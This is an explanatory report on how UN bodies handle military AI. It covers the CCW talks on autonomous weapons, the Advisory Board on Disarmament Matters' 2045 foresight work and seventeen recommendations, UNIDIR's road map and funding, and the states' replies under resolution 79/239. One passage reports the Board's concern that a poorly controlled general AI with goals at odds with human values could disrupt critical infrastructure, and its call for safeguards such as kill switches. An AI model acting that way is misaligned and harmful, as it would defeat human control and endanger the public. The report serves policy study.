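# Military AI in UN advisory bodies and disarmament forums, and the dispute over rules that can be verified

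## The UN's disarmament bodies and the terms of the debate

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan supplies, defend and attack computer networks, recommend targets and steer weapons. Since 2014, governments and UN-appointed experts have discussed how this affects war and which rules should govern it. They began with weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator. In 2014, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, held an expert meeting on these weapons in Geneva. The discussion has since spread to nuclear weapons and to military software that does not fire weapons, and UN documents now use the phrase "AI in the military domain" for the whole range. In *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025), the UN Secretary-General reported that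 some states had already tested or fielded drone swarms, AI-enabled cyber tools and systems that analyse surveillance data.

No single UN body is responsible for military AI. An official of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2026) said in April 2026 that some emerging technologies "still lack a dedicated home" in the UN's disarmament bodies. The choice of body matters because some can adopt a text over the objections of the major military powers, while in others a single member can block action.

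### Who may decide what

The UN's disarmament bodies, which diplomats call the disarmament machinery, have changed little since the General Assembly set up the present arrangement at a special session in 1978.

Every UN member has a seat in the First Committee, the part of the General Assembly that handles disarmament and international security. Members debate draft resolutions and then act on them, usually by vote. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, count votes on 49 of the 63 texts that passed in the 2025 session, plus 160 votes on single paragraphs. The drafts then go to the full Assembly for adoption. The UN Charter gives the Assembly power to make recommendations on disarmament, as the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will explains, so a resolution does not oblige any state to give up a weapon. But a majority can use a resolution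 to ask the Secretary-General for a report, convene a negotiating conference, or adopt a finished treaty text that states may then choose to join.

The Disarmament Commission also includes every UN member state. It meets for three weeks each spring, usually works on two topics over three years, and tries to agree on guidelines by consensus. In 1988 it produced one text on verification and another on confidence-building measures. UNODA's *United Nations Disarmament Commission* records no substantive outcome from 1999 until 2017. The most recent cycle broke down at the opening meeting in April 2026, when the United States refused to have emerging technologies on the agenda and argued that the Commission was the wrong forum for them (Flatoff, 2026, *UN Disarmament Commission Suspends Meeting over U.S. Objections*).

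The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is responsible for negotiating treaties. It has 65 members, sets its own agenda and works by consensus. According to UNODA, the Conference and its predecessors negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty. The Conference has negotiated nothing of substance since. Its members disagree about which treaty to negotiate first, and because procedural decisions also require consensus, one delegation can stop talks from starting.

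In all these bodies, consensus means that no state formally objects, even if some disagree. A government can let a text pass while recording its reservations, or it can "dissociate" itself from parts of the text by declaring that they do not commit it. Diplomats value consensus because the wording becomes "agreed language", which negotiators can reuse later without renegotiating it. Ebo and Prizeman note that wording from a contested vote is less likely to be treated this way.

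The CCW is separate from the 1978 machinery. It is a treaty whose 128 parties hold their own meetings and decide by consensus. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* describes a framework convention with general provisions and attached protocols that contain the prohibitions and restrictions. There are five protocols so far, and the parties can add more when a new weapon concerns them. States choose which protocols to accept, so the number of parties varies by protocol. In March 2025, UNODA listed 121 parties to Protocol I, which covers weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, and 99 to Protocol V.

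Talks on autonomous weapons take place in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which consists of government delegations and is open to every party to the convention. The name is misleading because the General Assembly also uses it for small panels that advise the Secretary-General. In either kind of group, a single objection can block a substantive report.

The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters has no power over states. According to UNODA, the Secretary-General picks the Board's fifteen members for their experience. They meet twice a year, advise him on the questions he puts to them, and act as trustees of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous research body in Geneva. The Board and UNIDIR can circulate ideas, but governments have to act on them. For 2026 and 2027, the Secretary-General has asked the Board to study confidence-building measures, according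 to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026).

### How a study becomes a treaty, or doesn't

The ban on blinding laser weapons progressed from expert study to a treaty. Sweden proposed in the First Committee in 1986 and 1987 that states prohibit the use of lasers against people, but the proposal met with indifference, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC then searched the specialist literature, found signs that someone was developing such weapons, and in 1989 began convening experts to establish whether anyone was likely to manufacture them on any scale.

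A study doesn't bind any state, so its supporters next need a mandate, a formal decision that sets what a body will work on and how far it may go. Supporters of a ban on blinding lasers got their mandate when the CCW's parties agreed that their 1995 Review Conference would consider a laser protocol. Before the conference opened, the United States pointed out that armies also used lasers for other purposes, such as guiding weapons, so Sweden and its allies narrowed the proposed ban to anti-personnel weapons. According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2014), this concession allowed many of the major military powers to accept the ban. The conference adopted Protocol IV on 13 October 1995, less than three weeks after opening. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the protocol needed twenty ratifications to become binding. Hungary provided the twentieth in early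 1998, and the protocol entered into force six months later.

The same conference was also meant to strengthen the CCW's rules on landmines. The same delegations worked on both tasks under the same decision rule, but SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that only the laser work was finished. Canada and other governments that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines took the issue out of the UN, and in 1997 they negotiated a treaty in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote.

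States can also block a text at the end of negotiations. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates arms exports. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it in April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

In 2023 the CCW's parties told their expert group on autonomous weapons to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", but did not tell it to negotiate a treaty. In November 2026 they extended the talks to 2028, again without committing to binding rules, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

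### One missile launcher, three kinds of AI

Different rules apply to autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and AI in nuclear command and control, though people often treat them as the same thing. In a hypothetical case that illustrates the differences, an army is hunting for a mobile missile launcher that its enemy has parked near a market town.

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) gives the usual characterisation, which is a system that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. For example, a loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target. It is an autonomous weapon if its software compares sensor data with a stored profile of a launcher, selects a vehicle and attacks it without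 a person confirming the choice.

Suppose that instead of such a drone, the army has software that combines aerial video with radio intercepts, marks one vehicle as a probable launcher and recommends a strike. An officer approves the strike and a pilot fires. The software is a decision-support system because a person formally decides, even if the officer had only twenty seconds and no other information.

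Finally, suppose the launcher can carry nuclear missiles. The enemy's early-warning centre uses AI to sort its sensor data, and the system flags the incoming strike as the start of an attack on the country's nuclear forces. Its leaders have minutes to decide whether to launch. This is AI in nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect a nuclear attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. The AI has changed what the leaders believe is happening without choosing a target.

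International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, covers the strike on the launcher whether the drone or the pilot carries it out. The attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians. They must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect, and they must take feasible precautions, such as waiting until the market has closed. In the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2024), the Secretary-General warned that AI target selection can make the duty of distinction harder to meet, in both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, because of unreliable data, errors in pattern recognition and a poor grasp of context. Targeting on a very large scale can make the other two duties harder to meet. A false alarm in the warning centre is not an attack, so the law on attacks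 has little bearing on it until somebody orders an attack.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions adds a duty that applies before any fighting. A state that has joined the Protocol must conduct a weapons review, which checks whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The loitering munition plainly needs a review. The need is less clear for the targeting software, which fires nothing, and less clear still for the warning system.

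The CCW talks cover only the loitering munition, so a protocol on autonomous weapons could ban that drone and leave the targeting software untouched. The software falls under a wider discussion that the General Assembly opened in late 2024 with a resolution calling for an examination of military AI "beyond weapon systems", in UNIDIR's words. The warning centre falls under a separate resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which the Assembly adopted in December 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Both resolutions are recommendations.

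All of these discussions raise the question of human control, meaning the degree of human judgement, and of power to intervene, that must remain over the use of force. Some states call the standard "meaningful human control", while the current draft in the CCW expert group uses "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Under either wording, control depends on more than a person's presence in the process. An officer who has twenty seconds to approve a strike may have very little control over it. An operator who confines a drone to a patch of empty desert for ten minutes may have a good deal, even without confirming any target.

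### Strategic stability

The nuclear part of the debate is mainly about strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive either to strike first in a crisis or to race to build arms.

Crisis instability occurs when rivals in a crisis have a reason to strike first. Suppose two rivals have 100 missile launchers each, and each believes the other could find and destroy ten of them in a surprise attack. Each would expect to keep ninety, which is plenty for retaliation, so neither side would gain by going first and neither would have to hurry. If better tracking, perhaps with the help of AI, raised the ten to ninety-five, each side would expect to keep only five. In a crisis, its leaders would then have a reason to fire before they lost the rest, and their rivals, knowing this, would have a reason to pre-empt them.

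An arms race can develop without a crisis. The side that feels exposed builds another hundred launchers, the other side buys more sensors to find them, and after ten years both have spent heavily and neither is any safer. Arms races and crises can make each other worse, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. For example, a hotline might calm a crisis, but it would not stop anyone from building launchers.

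### Promises, checks and penalties

Governments can adopt a rule as law or as a political commitment. A treaty or protocol legally binds the states that consent to it, normally by ratification, and a state that breaks it violates international law and owes other states a remedy. A government that ignores a political commitment, such as a declaration or a code of conduct, may damage its reputation but incurs no legal liability. Political texts are quicker to conclude because no parliament has to ratify them, and negotiators sometimes fall back on them. Ebo and Prizeman write that the 2001 UN conference on the illicit trade in small arms began with a binding instrument in view but ended with a political programme of action.

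A rule's legal form doesn't determine how strict it is or whether anyone will check compliance. A binding treaty can be vaguer than a declaration. The debate uses three more terms to discuss checking, which the example of the rivals with their launchers can illustrate. Suppose they sign a treaty that caps each side at 100 launchers.

Verification is how each side checks whether the other is keeping to an agreed cap on weapons, for instance by exchanging declarations, comparing them with satellite images and sending inspectors. Enforcement is the response to a violation, such as protests, sanctions, a referral to the UN Security Council or the complying side's withdrawal from the treaty. A confidence-building measure, such as a crisis hotline or advance notice of a test launch, makes it less likely that one side will mistake an exercise for an attack, but it doesn't limit weapons. In the 2026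 United Nations report, the Advisory Board credits crisis channels and launch notifications with continuing to reduce the risk of miscalculation even as relations between states get worse.

A rule can have any of these without the others. Protocol IV on blinding lasers is legally binding but took effect without verification procedures, which FAS said a 2001 review conference could consider. Enforcement is often the weakest part. In 2026, several members of the Advisory Board told colleagues that the existing rules of international law were adequate and that the main problem was a lack of implementation, enforcement and compliance.

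## What the Secretary-General's expert advisers have said about AI

The Advisory Board has advised Secretaries-General since 1978, as António Guterres noted in *Urging Responsible, Peaceful Use of Science, Technology, Secretary-General Welcomes Advisory Board* (2024). It holds two closed sessions a year, one in Geneva and one in New York, each lasting about three days. Some members write short "food-for-thought" papers for their colleagues, and outside specialists brief the Board. The chair sends the recommendations to the Secretary-General, who reports on the Board's work to the General Assembly each year.

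Members of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters serve in a personal capacity. In 2014 Angela Kane, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, asked them to act as "independent thinkers and innovators" and not for their governments, according to UNODA's *Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters concludes its 61st session* (2014). Many still have close ties to governments. The 2013 Board included a senior US State Department official, a deputy director in the Russian foreign ministry and a Chinese disarmament ambassador. By 2025 most of the fifteen members were academics, heads of research institutes or former officials. Jamaica's ambassador to Japan chaired the Board, and the others included an American former arms control negotiator, the director of a Moscow research centre, a Chinese diplomat, and members from Nigeria, Brazil, Kuwait and South Korea.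 People from rival powers therefore work on the same text, which gives its conclusions some weight and probably also keeps them general.

### Early advice on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons came before the Board in 2013, when Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asked it to consider emerging technologies. According to the 2013 United Nations report, members kept returning to drones and had trouble focusing on any one aspect of the subject. They disagreed about whether drones differ in any important way from manned aircraft and whether they were a matter for arms control.

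The members then sorted weapons by the operator's role. In a "human-in-the-loop" system, the machine carries out tasks that a person delegates to it and controls. A "human-on-the-loop" system can run the targeting process itself, but a supervisor can, at least in theory, override it in real time. "Human-out-of-the-loop" systems are fully autonomous weapons. Armed drones at the time had remote pilots, so the members concluded that the concerns they raised were mainly about whether states respected existing law. They thought fully autonomous weapons might need new disarmament measures. Some argued that states should prohibit such technologies before anyone developed them for military use, and cited the ban on blinding lasers as a good example.

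The Board advised Ban to commission a study and then to promote talks, either in an existing forum such as the CCW or in a new dialogue between governments. It thought the talks might lead to a code of conduct or a road map, and mentioned legislation only as a possibility "if necessary".

That November, Ban urged the CCW's parties to look at all aspects of autonomous weapons. UNODA reported that he told the Board in March 2014 that he had acted on its recommendations. The parties began their talks the same year, and the Board noted that its advice had succeeded, according to the 2014 United Nations report. The Board deserves only part of the credit, since it had itself observed in 2013 that autonomous weapons were drawing growing international attention, and the decision to meet was up to the CCW's parties. The study had a smaller follow-up, a project UNIDIR started in 2014 that brought together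 experts on the technology, law and ethics of autonomous weapons.

The Board's 2017 agenda included an item on AI's impact on international security, according to UNODA. UNODA's *Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2018) lists a broader item on that year's agenda, covering developments in science and technology.

### Looking ahead to 2045

The Board did its most extensive work on AI in 2024 and 2025. Guterres asked it to look ahead to 2045, the UN's centenary, and identify how advances in science and technology might affect peace and security, how they might combine with existing weapons, and how the UN could respond.

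UNIDIR and UNODA designed the method around "futures wheels". Participants put a change at the centre of a diagram and write its direct effects in a ring around it. They then ask what each effect would lead to, which gives a second ring, and repeat the question for a third. For example, a group might start with armies using AI to recommend targets. The first ring could include more strikes per day, the second officers with less time to check each target, and the third more mistaken attacks. Each ring can hold benefits as well as harms. The 2024 United Nations report describes the purpose as understanding possible futures, not predicting one.

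Members first mapped the technologies that mattered for weapons and warfare. Besides AI, their list covered information and communications technology, quantum technologies, autonomy, data science, biotechnology, space and aerospace, and new materials and manufacturing methods, such as the 3D printing of guns. Next they examined five trends:

- growing reliance on digital technology and data
- the changing role of companies, armed groups and other non-state actors
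- the convergence of technologies with one another
- the spread of technology and the competition for an advantage in it
- the malicious use and proliferation of new technologies

The advisers considered how these trends would affect conflict, disarmament, development and human rights. In the second year they looked for gaps in existing rules and drafted recommendations.

A futures wheel shows how one development might lead to another but gives no probabilities, and the Board did not test any systems. The Board's findings are the judgement of experienced people, and most concern what AI "could" or "might" do.

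Members of the Board thought that AI surveillance and prediction could give commanders a better picture of the battlefield, but could also leave so little time for decisions that a conflict escalates unintentionally. They also warned that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, could lead soldiers to overlook important details or alternatives. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Board that having a person in control does not always produce a good result, particularly when the machine gives that person more information than they can absorb.

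Board members were "alarmed" at the idea of putting AI into nuclear command and control. They feared that it would leave leaders less time in a crisis, that an adversary could corrupt the data a system relies on, and that commanders could not see how the system had reached its conclusion. They thought that in some circumstances a state might feel compelled to use nuclear weapons first. But the Board's Russian member, Anton Khlopkov, said that AI could also improve early warning, so its effect on stability would depend on how states used and regulated it. The Board agreed that people must stay in control of nuclear decisions for as long as nuclear weapons exist.

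The Board also considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed human ability across most intellectual tasks. Its American member, Rose Gottemoeller, argued that nuclear deterrence relies on rivals being able to predict each other's decisions, which AGI could make harder. The Board added that an AGI system that was poorly controlled or had goals at odds with human values could do large-scale harm, for instance by disrupting critical infrastructure. In the 2025 United Nations report, it expected that governments, scientists and companies would need to discuss safeguards such as "kill switches" before AGI became widespread, but it set no date for those discussions.

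Some members saw uses for AI in disarmament. Software that analyses satellite images could help inspectors and civil society groups monitor nuclear arsenals, and AI inventory systems could make it harder to divert weapons from stockpiles. The Board as a whole was sceptical of the idea that new technology solves military problems. It warned that this belief could fuel an arms race and encourage armies to field weapons without enough testing.

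### Seventeen recommendations and what followed

The Board published 17 recommendations in July 2025, under five headings that it called pathways:

- International law: states should comply with it, carry out weapons reviews and consider new rules where they find gaps (recommendations 1 to 5).
- Assessment: states should invest in technology that helps disarmament and agree on how to classify risks (6 and 7).
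- Existing forums: states should use the UN bodies they already have (8 to 10).
- Preparedness: states should share knowledge and train officials in countries with less expertise (11 to 13).
- Wider participation: companies, researchers and the public should have a part in the debate (14 to 17).

The legal recommendations leave open whether states need a treaty on military AI. The Board recalled Guterres's view that international law should ban machines that can take lives without human control, and said that such weapons urgently needed "guardrails". It did not recommend a ban, but asked states to assess whether they need additional rules and, where they find gaps, to respond with best practices, norms, legally binding instruments or other agreements. It also suggested that they examine a framework instrument, and gave the CCW as an example. Both supporters of a treaty and governments that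 prefer voluntary norms can quote this passage. None of the 17 recommendations mentions nuclear command and control or AGI, although members had discussed both at length.

In Recommendation 8, the Board asked states to hold structured discussions on military AI through the First Committee. States held a UN exchange on the subject in Geneva in June 2026, but the Board's influence on that is hard to separate from the General Assembly's own earlier work. In December 2024, the Assembly had already asked the Secretary-General for a report on military AI, and the Board told states to build on that report.

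The Board also wanted the Disarmament Commission to draw up guiding principles on science and technology. This looked feasible in 2025, because the Commission had put emerging technologies on its agenda for 2024 to 2026. The US objection in April 2026 ended that prospect.

Three of the Board's recommendations required action only from the Secretary-General. The Board recommended that he hold regular meetings of the chairs of the scientific advisory bodies that serve the different disarmament treaties and forums, so they could compare what they expected from new technology. This matters because a development such as AI-assisted biology falls between several treaties. The Board also recommended that he consider a high-level summit on the military uses of new technologies, alongside the General Assembly, before 2030, and that he include the subject in one of the Board's future programmes.

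In Recommendation 13, the Board asked states to request and pay for a UNIDIR database of good practices. The Board's members are also UNIDIR's trustees, so they were asking governments to fund the institute they oversee. UNIDIR has since launched a Science and Technology Watchtower, but the 2026 United Nations report does not connect it with the recommendation.

The Board discussed a permanent UN body to monitor scientific and technological developments relevant to peace and security, but decided that the idea needed further discussion before it could make a definite recommendation. It weakened or dropped some other ideas from 2024. Board members had discussed a long-term global compact on emerging technologies and a joint statement by the five permanent members of the Security Council, but neither is among the 17 recommendations.

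### The 2026–2027 programme

The Board suggested six topics for its future work, including the military uses of new technologies, compliance with disarmament agreements, and reform of the UN's disarmament bodies. Guterres instead chose confidence-building measures as the theme for 2026 and 2027. The Board would apply these measures to several areas, including new technologies.

In June 2026 the Board organised this work around five focus areas:

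- reaffirming international law, and transparency and confidence-building measures
- avoiding escalation, especially where nuclear weapons are involved
- rebuilding trust through dialogue and diplomacy
- limiting harm to civilians, including by protecting critical infrastructure
- keeping the UN at the centre of the effort and using its technical expertise to help states

Members will meet next in Geneva from 13 to 15 January 2027 and will complete their recommendations in June 2027.

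The Board's interim 2026 report identifies difficulties with measures for military AI. The measures need a clear scope, but members had not settled whether to address accidents, hostile acts or both, whom to cover, or what to prevent. States also differ widely in technical skill. A measure that only advanced militaries can carry out might create a two-tier system, so the Board treats training and technical help as part of the measure.

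Members expected that confidence-building measures for emerging technologies would "remain incremental and non-binding in the near term". Such measures are usually voluntary, so this expectation is consistent with the 2025 advice, which left room for binding rules. One member, the law professor Thompson Chengeta, told his colleagues that most states favoured new agreements to fill gaps, while others thought existing law was sufficient if states applied it properly. He cautioned that small technical gestures could not restore trust that states had lost by breaking fundamental legal rules.

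Mely Caballero-Anthony, a security scholar in Singapore and a former Board member, noted that states most need confidence-building measures when trust is lowest, which is also when they are least willing to cooperate. The Board responded by looking for modest steps that can work without a wider political agreement, such as technical contacts and informal talks between experts.

### UNIDIR's roundtable and regional consultations

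The Board meets for about six days a year, and UNIDIR carries on the research between sessions. In March 2024 the institute gathered experts in Bellagio, Italy, for the first Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, which it launched with support from Microsoft. UNIDIR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists the six themes that participants chose:

- building a knowledge base
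- building trust
- the human element in the use of AI
- data practices
- managing a system through its whole life cycle, from design to retirement
- destabilisation, meaning AI's effects on security between states

UNIDIR used these themes to organise an open conference in Geneva in March 2025, where officials and experts explained how their countries approach military AI. Afina and Mannsperger's *Benchmark I* describes the Dutch navy's Goalkeeper gun system, which targets incoming missiles and operates largely autonomously, but runs on an optimisation algorithm that the Dutch defence ministry does not count as AI. A rule about AI could therefore miss an autonomous weapon like Goalkeeper, and most military AI falls outside the scope of a rule about autonomous weapons.

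The national presentations also differed on the obstacles to agreement. Singapore's speaker objected to training for officials that covers only the risks of AI, saying it leaves states unable to judge the technology for themselves. China said the main obstacle is a lack of trust, which it attributes partly to export controls that it regards as an attempt to contain its development.

Later in 2025 UNIDIR facilitated five regional consultations, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain organised them to prepare for a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The REAIM summit series began outside the UN in 2023. South Korea and Spain paid for the study of the consultations' results.

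Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) found that participants agreed that priorities included complying with international law, reducing risk, working with industry, and turning principles into procedures that armed forces can use. Many states had drafted or revised national AI strategies since a similar round of meetings in 2024. They worried about armed groups acquiring AI, escalation between nuclear-armed states, and the security of their supply chains. They also reported wide gaps in expertise, data and infrastructure, and many preferred that governments deliberate at the UN rather than in outside initiatives.

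At each meeting, participants also worked through a fictional scenario in which they had to buy and use AI systems for electronic warfare, drone-swarm surveillance and decision support. Afina concluded from the exercise that accountability depends heavily on choices made well before combat, such as how designers lay out a screen, what a buyer requires from the supplier, and what records everyone keeps. The consultations are good evidence of what officials and specialists in different regions care about, but weaker evidence of what governments would accept in a negotiation, where they would have to commit themselves.

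### A ten-step road map and a new centre

UNIDIR's own advice is more detailed than the Board's. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, July 2025) sets out a ten-step road map, which the institute also submitted to the UN's consultation on military AI.

The single global step is a process under UN auspices to discuss all military uses of AI. States would first agree on core principles and could later develop them into voluntary norms, either a code of conduct or a political declaration with technical guidance on testing. The same process could produce confidence-building measures and training programmes. In the two regional steps, regional organisations would adapt such measures to local conditions and share their experience with one another.

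The other seven steps are for individual governments. Each government would write a military AI strategy, set up review bodies, make its policies more transparent, and control the quality of its data. It would also manage the risks of each system from design to retirement, train its personnel, and revise its operational guidelines and rules of engagement. A government could start on all of these without an international agreement.

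The road map does not propose a treaty, though Persi Paoli and colleagues write that voluntary norms could become a foundation for "future multilateral instruments". It therefore does more to help governments that already want to act responsibly than to restrain those that don't. States also disagree about what the military domain includes. Some use their armed forces for policing, border control or disaster relief, and others only for fighting wars, so one set of principles would cover quite different activities in different countries.

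On 17 June 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva for its work on the subject. In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), its director, Robin Geiss, said that many groups were working on AI governance in separate communities that did not connect well. The centre will study agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), the spread of AI capabilities, and the links between AI, cyber operations and biological threats. It also plans to produce guidance for national defence strategies and a lexicon of AI security terms. According to UNIDIR, an advisory council will provide expertise, and the centre will host a forum open to governments, companies, academics and campaigners. Geiss said that the aim was better coordination and not "a single, unified framework". The forum can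 reduce the fragmentation only if governments and companies bring their discussions to it.

### Who pays for UNIDIR

UNIDIR depends almost entirely on voluntary contributions. Its revenue fell from $14.3 million in 2024 to $12.5 million in 2025 but has since recovered, and by the middle of 2026 it had received $13.2 million from 36 donors. The UN contributed $786,500 from its regular budget in 2025, less than 6 per cent of the institute's spending that year. The UN cut this grant by a fifth for 2026, so it no longer covers the salaries of the director and the executive officer.

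Donors earmarked 94 per cent of UNIDIR's revenue for particular purposes in 2023, up from 75 per cent in 2018. The risks became clear in 2025, when the United States suspended all its funding and then restored only part of it. UNIDIR lost a net $1.3 million and abolished three posts. It also had to return almost $1.4 million to the donor funding a database on how states carry out the Biological Weapons Convention.

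All five permanent members of the Security Council help fund UNIDIR, which makes it harder to accuse the institute of serving one of them. Microsoft, which has an interest in how governments treat AI, supports the programme that works on it. Nothing in the UN reports suggests that any donor has changed a finding. Earmarking is more likely to affect which questions UNIDIR studies, and a subject that no donor wants to pay for may get little attention.

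UNIDIR's independence within the UN is a separate concern. In 2013 UN managers proposed placing it in a larger structure, and the Board complained that they promised to protect the institute's research independence but "offered no evidence" of how they would do so. In September 2025 Guterres proposed consolidating UNIDIR into UNODA as part of a cost-saving reform, and he too promised to respect its research independence. UNODA is part of the UN Secretariat and works for the Secretary-General and member states, so researchers inside it might find it harder to criticise either.

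In June 2026 the trustees endorsed a compromise under which UNIDIR and UNODA will plan their work together and share some support services, with closer integration from 2028, while UNIDIR keeps its existing statute. The trustees considered this practical but again stressed the need to protect UNIDIR's autonomy.

### The reach of expert advice

The Board has had most effect when it asked for what governments were already prepared to do. In 2013 it proposed talks in an existing forum on weapons that few armies had, and the talks began within a year. Its proposal for principles from the Disarmament Commission was no more radical, since it asked only for guidelines, but a single government was able to stop the work.

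Jina Kim, a South Korean member, told the Board in 2024 that states generally resist arms control once a weapon is widely deployed, strategically valuable or uniquely effective. In 2013 the Board described a "rare opportunity" to act before autonomous weapons arrived. Its early advice helped to start a discussion, but the discussion did not produce rules in time. In 2025 the Board counted military AI among the technologies "already causing widespread civilian harm".

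Experts can still help governments that want help, for example with a weapons review or a procurement policy, and they can give diplomats from rival states a common vocabulary. They cannot make states willing to negotiate, and the Board itself found in 2026 that some states lacked that will. They also depend on the interest of the person they advise. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor who did not ask for the recommendations will receive them when they are due in June 2027.

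## General Assembly talks on all military uses of AI

By 2024 armed forces were using AI for far more than autonomous weapons, but the CCW's expert group could discuss only those weapons, and states outside the convention had no say in its decisions. The Netherlands and South Korea therefore took the wider subject of military AI to the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote. They wanted states to discuss who is responsible when AI makes a mistake, whether anyone can trust it with life-and-death decisions, and how to prevent a new arms race, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024).

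The same two governments had hosted the first summits on responsible military AI, in 2023 and 2024. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, the organisers excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and some invited states did not attend. A UN discussion would be open to all of these states.

### Why the UN's civilian AI bodies leave armies out

The UN also has two AI bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025 and limited to the non-military domain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research on the technology's effects, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and others together to discuss policy. The Assembly approved the 40-member panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, over strong objections from the United States, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel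 on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

This limit matches how the Assembly divides its work, with arms and security in the First Committee and economic development in the Second. It probably made the two bodies easier to create, since governments did not have to worry that outsiders would examine their military programmes.

Proposals that leave out military uses can also divide states. In November 2026 Russia submitted a draft on AI governance to the Second Committee, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The text covered only non-military uses, but the United States and the European Union objected to it, and the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) puts the number of abstentions at 47, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) puts it at 42.

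The line between civilian and military AI is also hard to draw. *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* points out that armed forces often build on general-purpose models, and that the same companies sell to civilian and military customers. If a hospital and an air force license the same model, the scientific panel can study the hospital's use of it but not the air force's. The paper, by Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta of the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, argues that states should start from the principles they have already accepted for civilian AI and add special military rules only where they need them.

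### Resolution 79/239 and the states' replies

The First Committee approved the Dutch and South Korean draft on 6 November 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, and Belarus and Ethiopia were among those that abstained. The United States voted in favour. The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 79/239 on 24 December.

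In the resolution, the Assembly affirmed that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the opportunities and challenges, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", which kept this consultation separate from the CCW talks.

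On 12 February 2025, UNODA asked governments to submit their views for the report by 11 April. Thirty-one states and the European Union replied, including China, India, Israel and Russia but not the United States. Egypt was the only African state to reply. Another 18 replies came from non-governmental sources, mostly campaign groups, and Microsoft was the only company to send one. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025, document A/80/78) reproduces the replies after a short summary. About one in six UN members replied, so the summary shows the range of opinion but not how many states hold each view.

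States named many of the same benefits, such as faster analysis of surveillance data, better logistics and less danger for soldiers who dispose of bombs. They also shared worries about having less time for decisions, trusting machines too much and a widening technological gap between countries. But they disagreed about how AI would affect civilians. Several governments argued that it could help commanders comply with humanitarian law by giving them more information about civilians near a target. Several others feared that it would lead to indiscriminate force and leave nobody accountable. Both claims could be true, since an army can use better information about a town either to avoid strikes or to carry out more of them.

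### Disagreements over scope and forum

Several states wanted any discussion of military AI to include autonomous weapons. Others thought the CCW talks and the new discussion should complement each other. Some favoured having the CCW's expert group discuss the whole subject, but others replied that its mandate is too specific and that too few states belong to the convention.

In its reply, Argentina welcomed the wider discussion but wanted narrow rules. It called non-lethal AI a legitimate and valuable tool for defence, and listed logistics, intelligence processing, cyberdefence and training as priorities. It wanted a clear distinction between lethal and non-lethal uses and a guarantee of significant human control, and it opposed "general or premature regulations" that would limit defensive technology. Under this approach, software that plans fuel deliveries would face few restrictions. Targeting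 software is harder to classify because it helps people choose whom to attack but does not kill anyone itself.

The sponsors took a broader view. The Netherlands had presented the subject as everything armies do with AI, including predicting behaviour and telling friend from foe. India also takes a broad view of human responsibility. According to NDTV, its ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said in June 2026 that human judgement and oversight must continue "throughout the AI lifecycle" and that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines".

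China and Russia both want the UN to discuss military AI, but they differ on what should follow. China supports a new UN process and, at least in public, a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Just Security nonetheless expects China to be cautious about anything that would soon limit its military advantages. Russia rejects binding rules and accepts a dialogue only if it works by consensus.

In 2025, states disagreed even about vocabulary. Many insisted on human control, but others said that phrases such as "meaningful human control" had no clear definition and could hamper legitimate research. Several objected to the term "responsible" use, on which the Dutch and South Korean summits are based, because states had never agreed on it by consensus.

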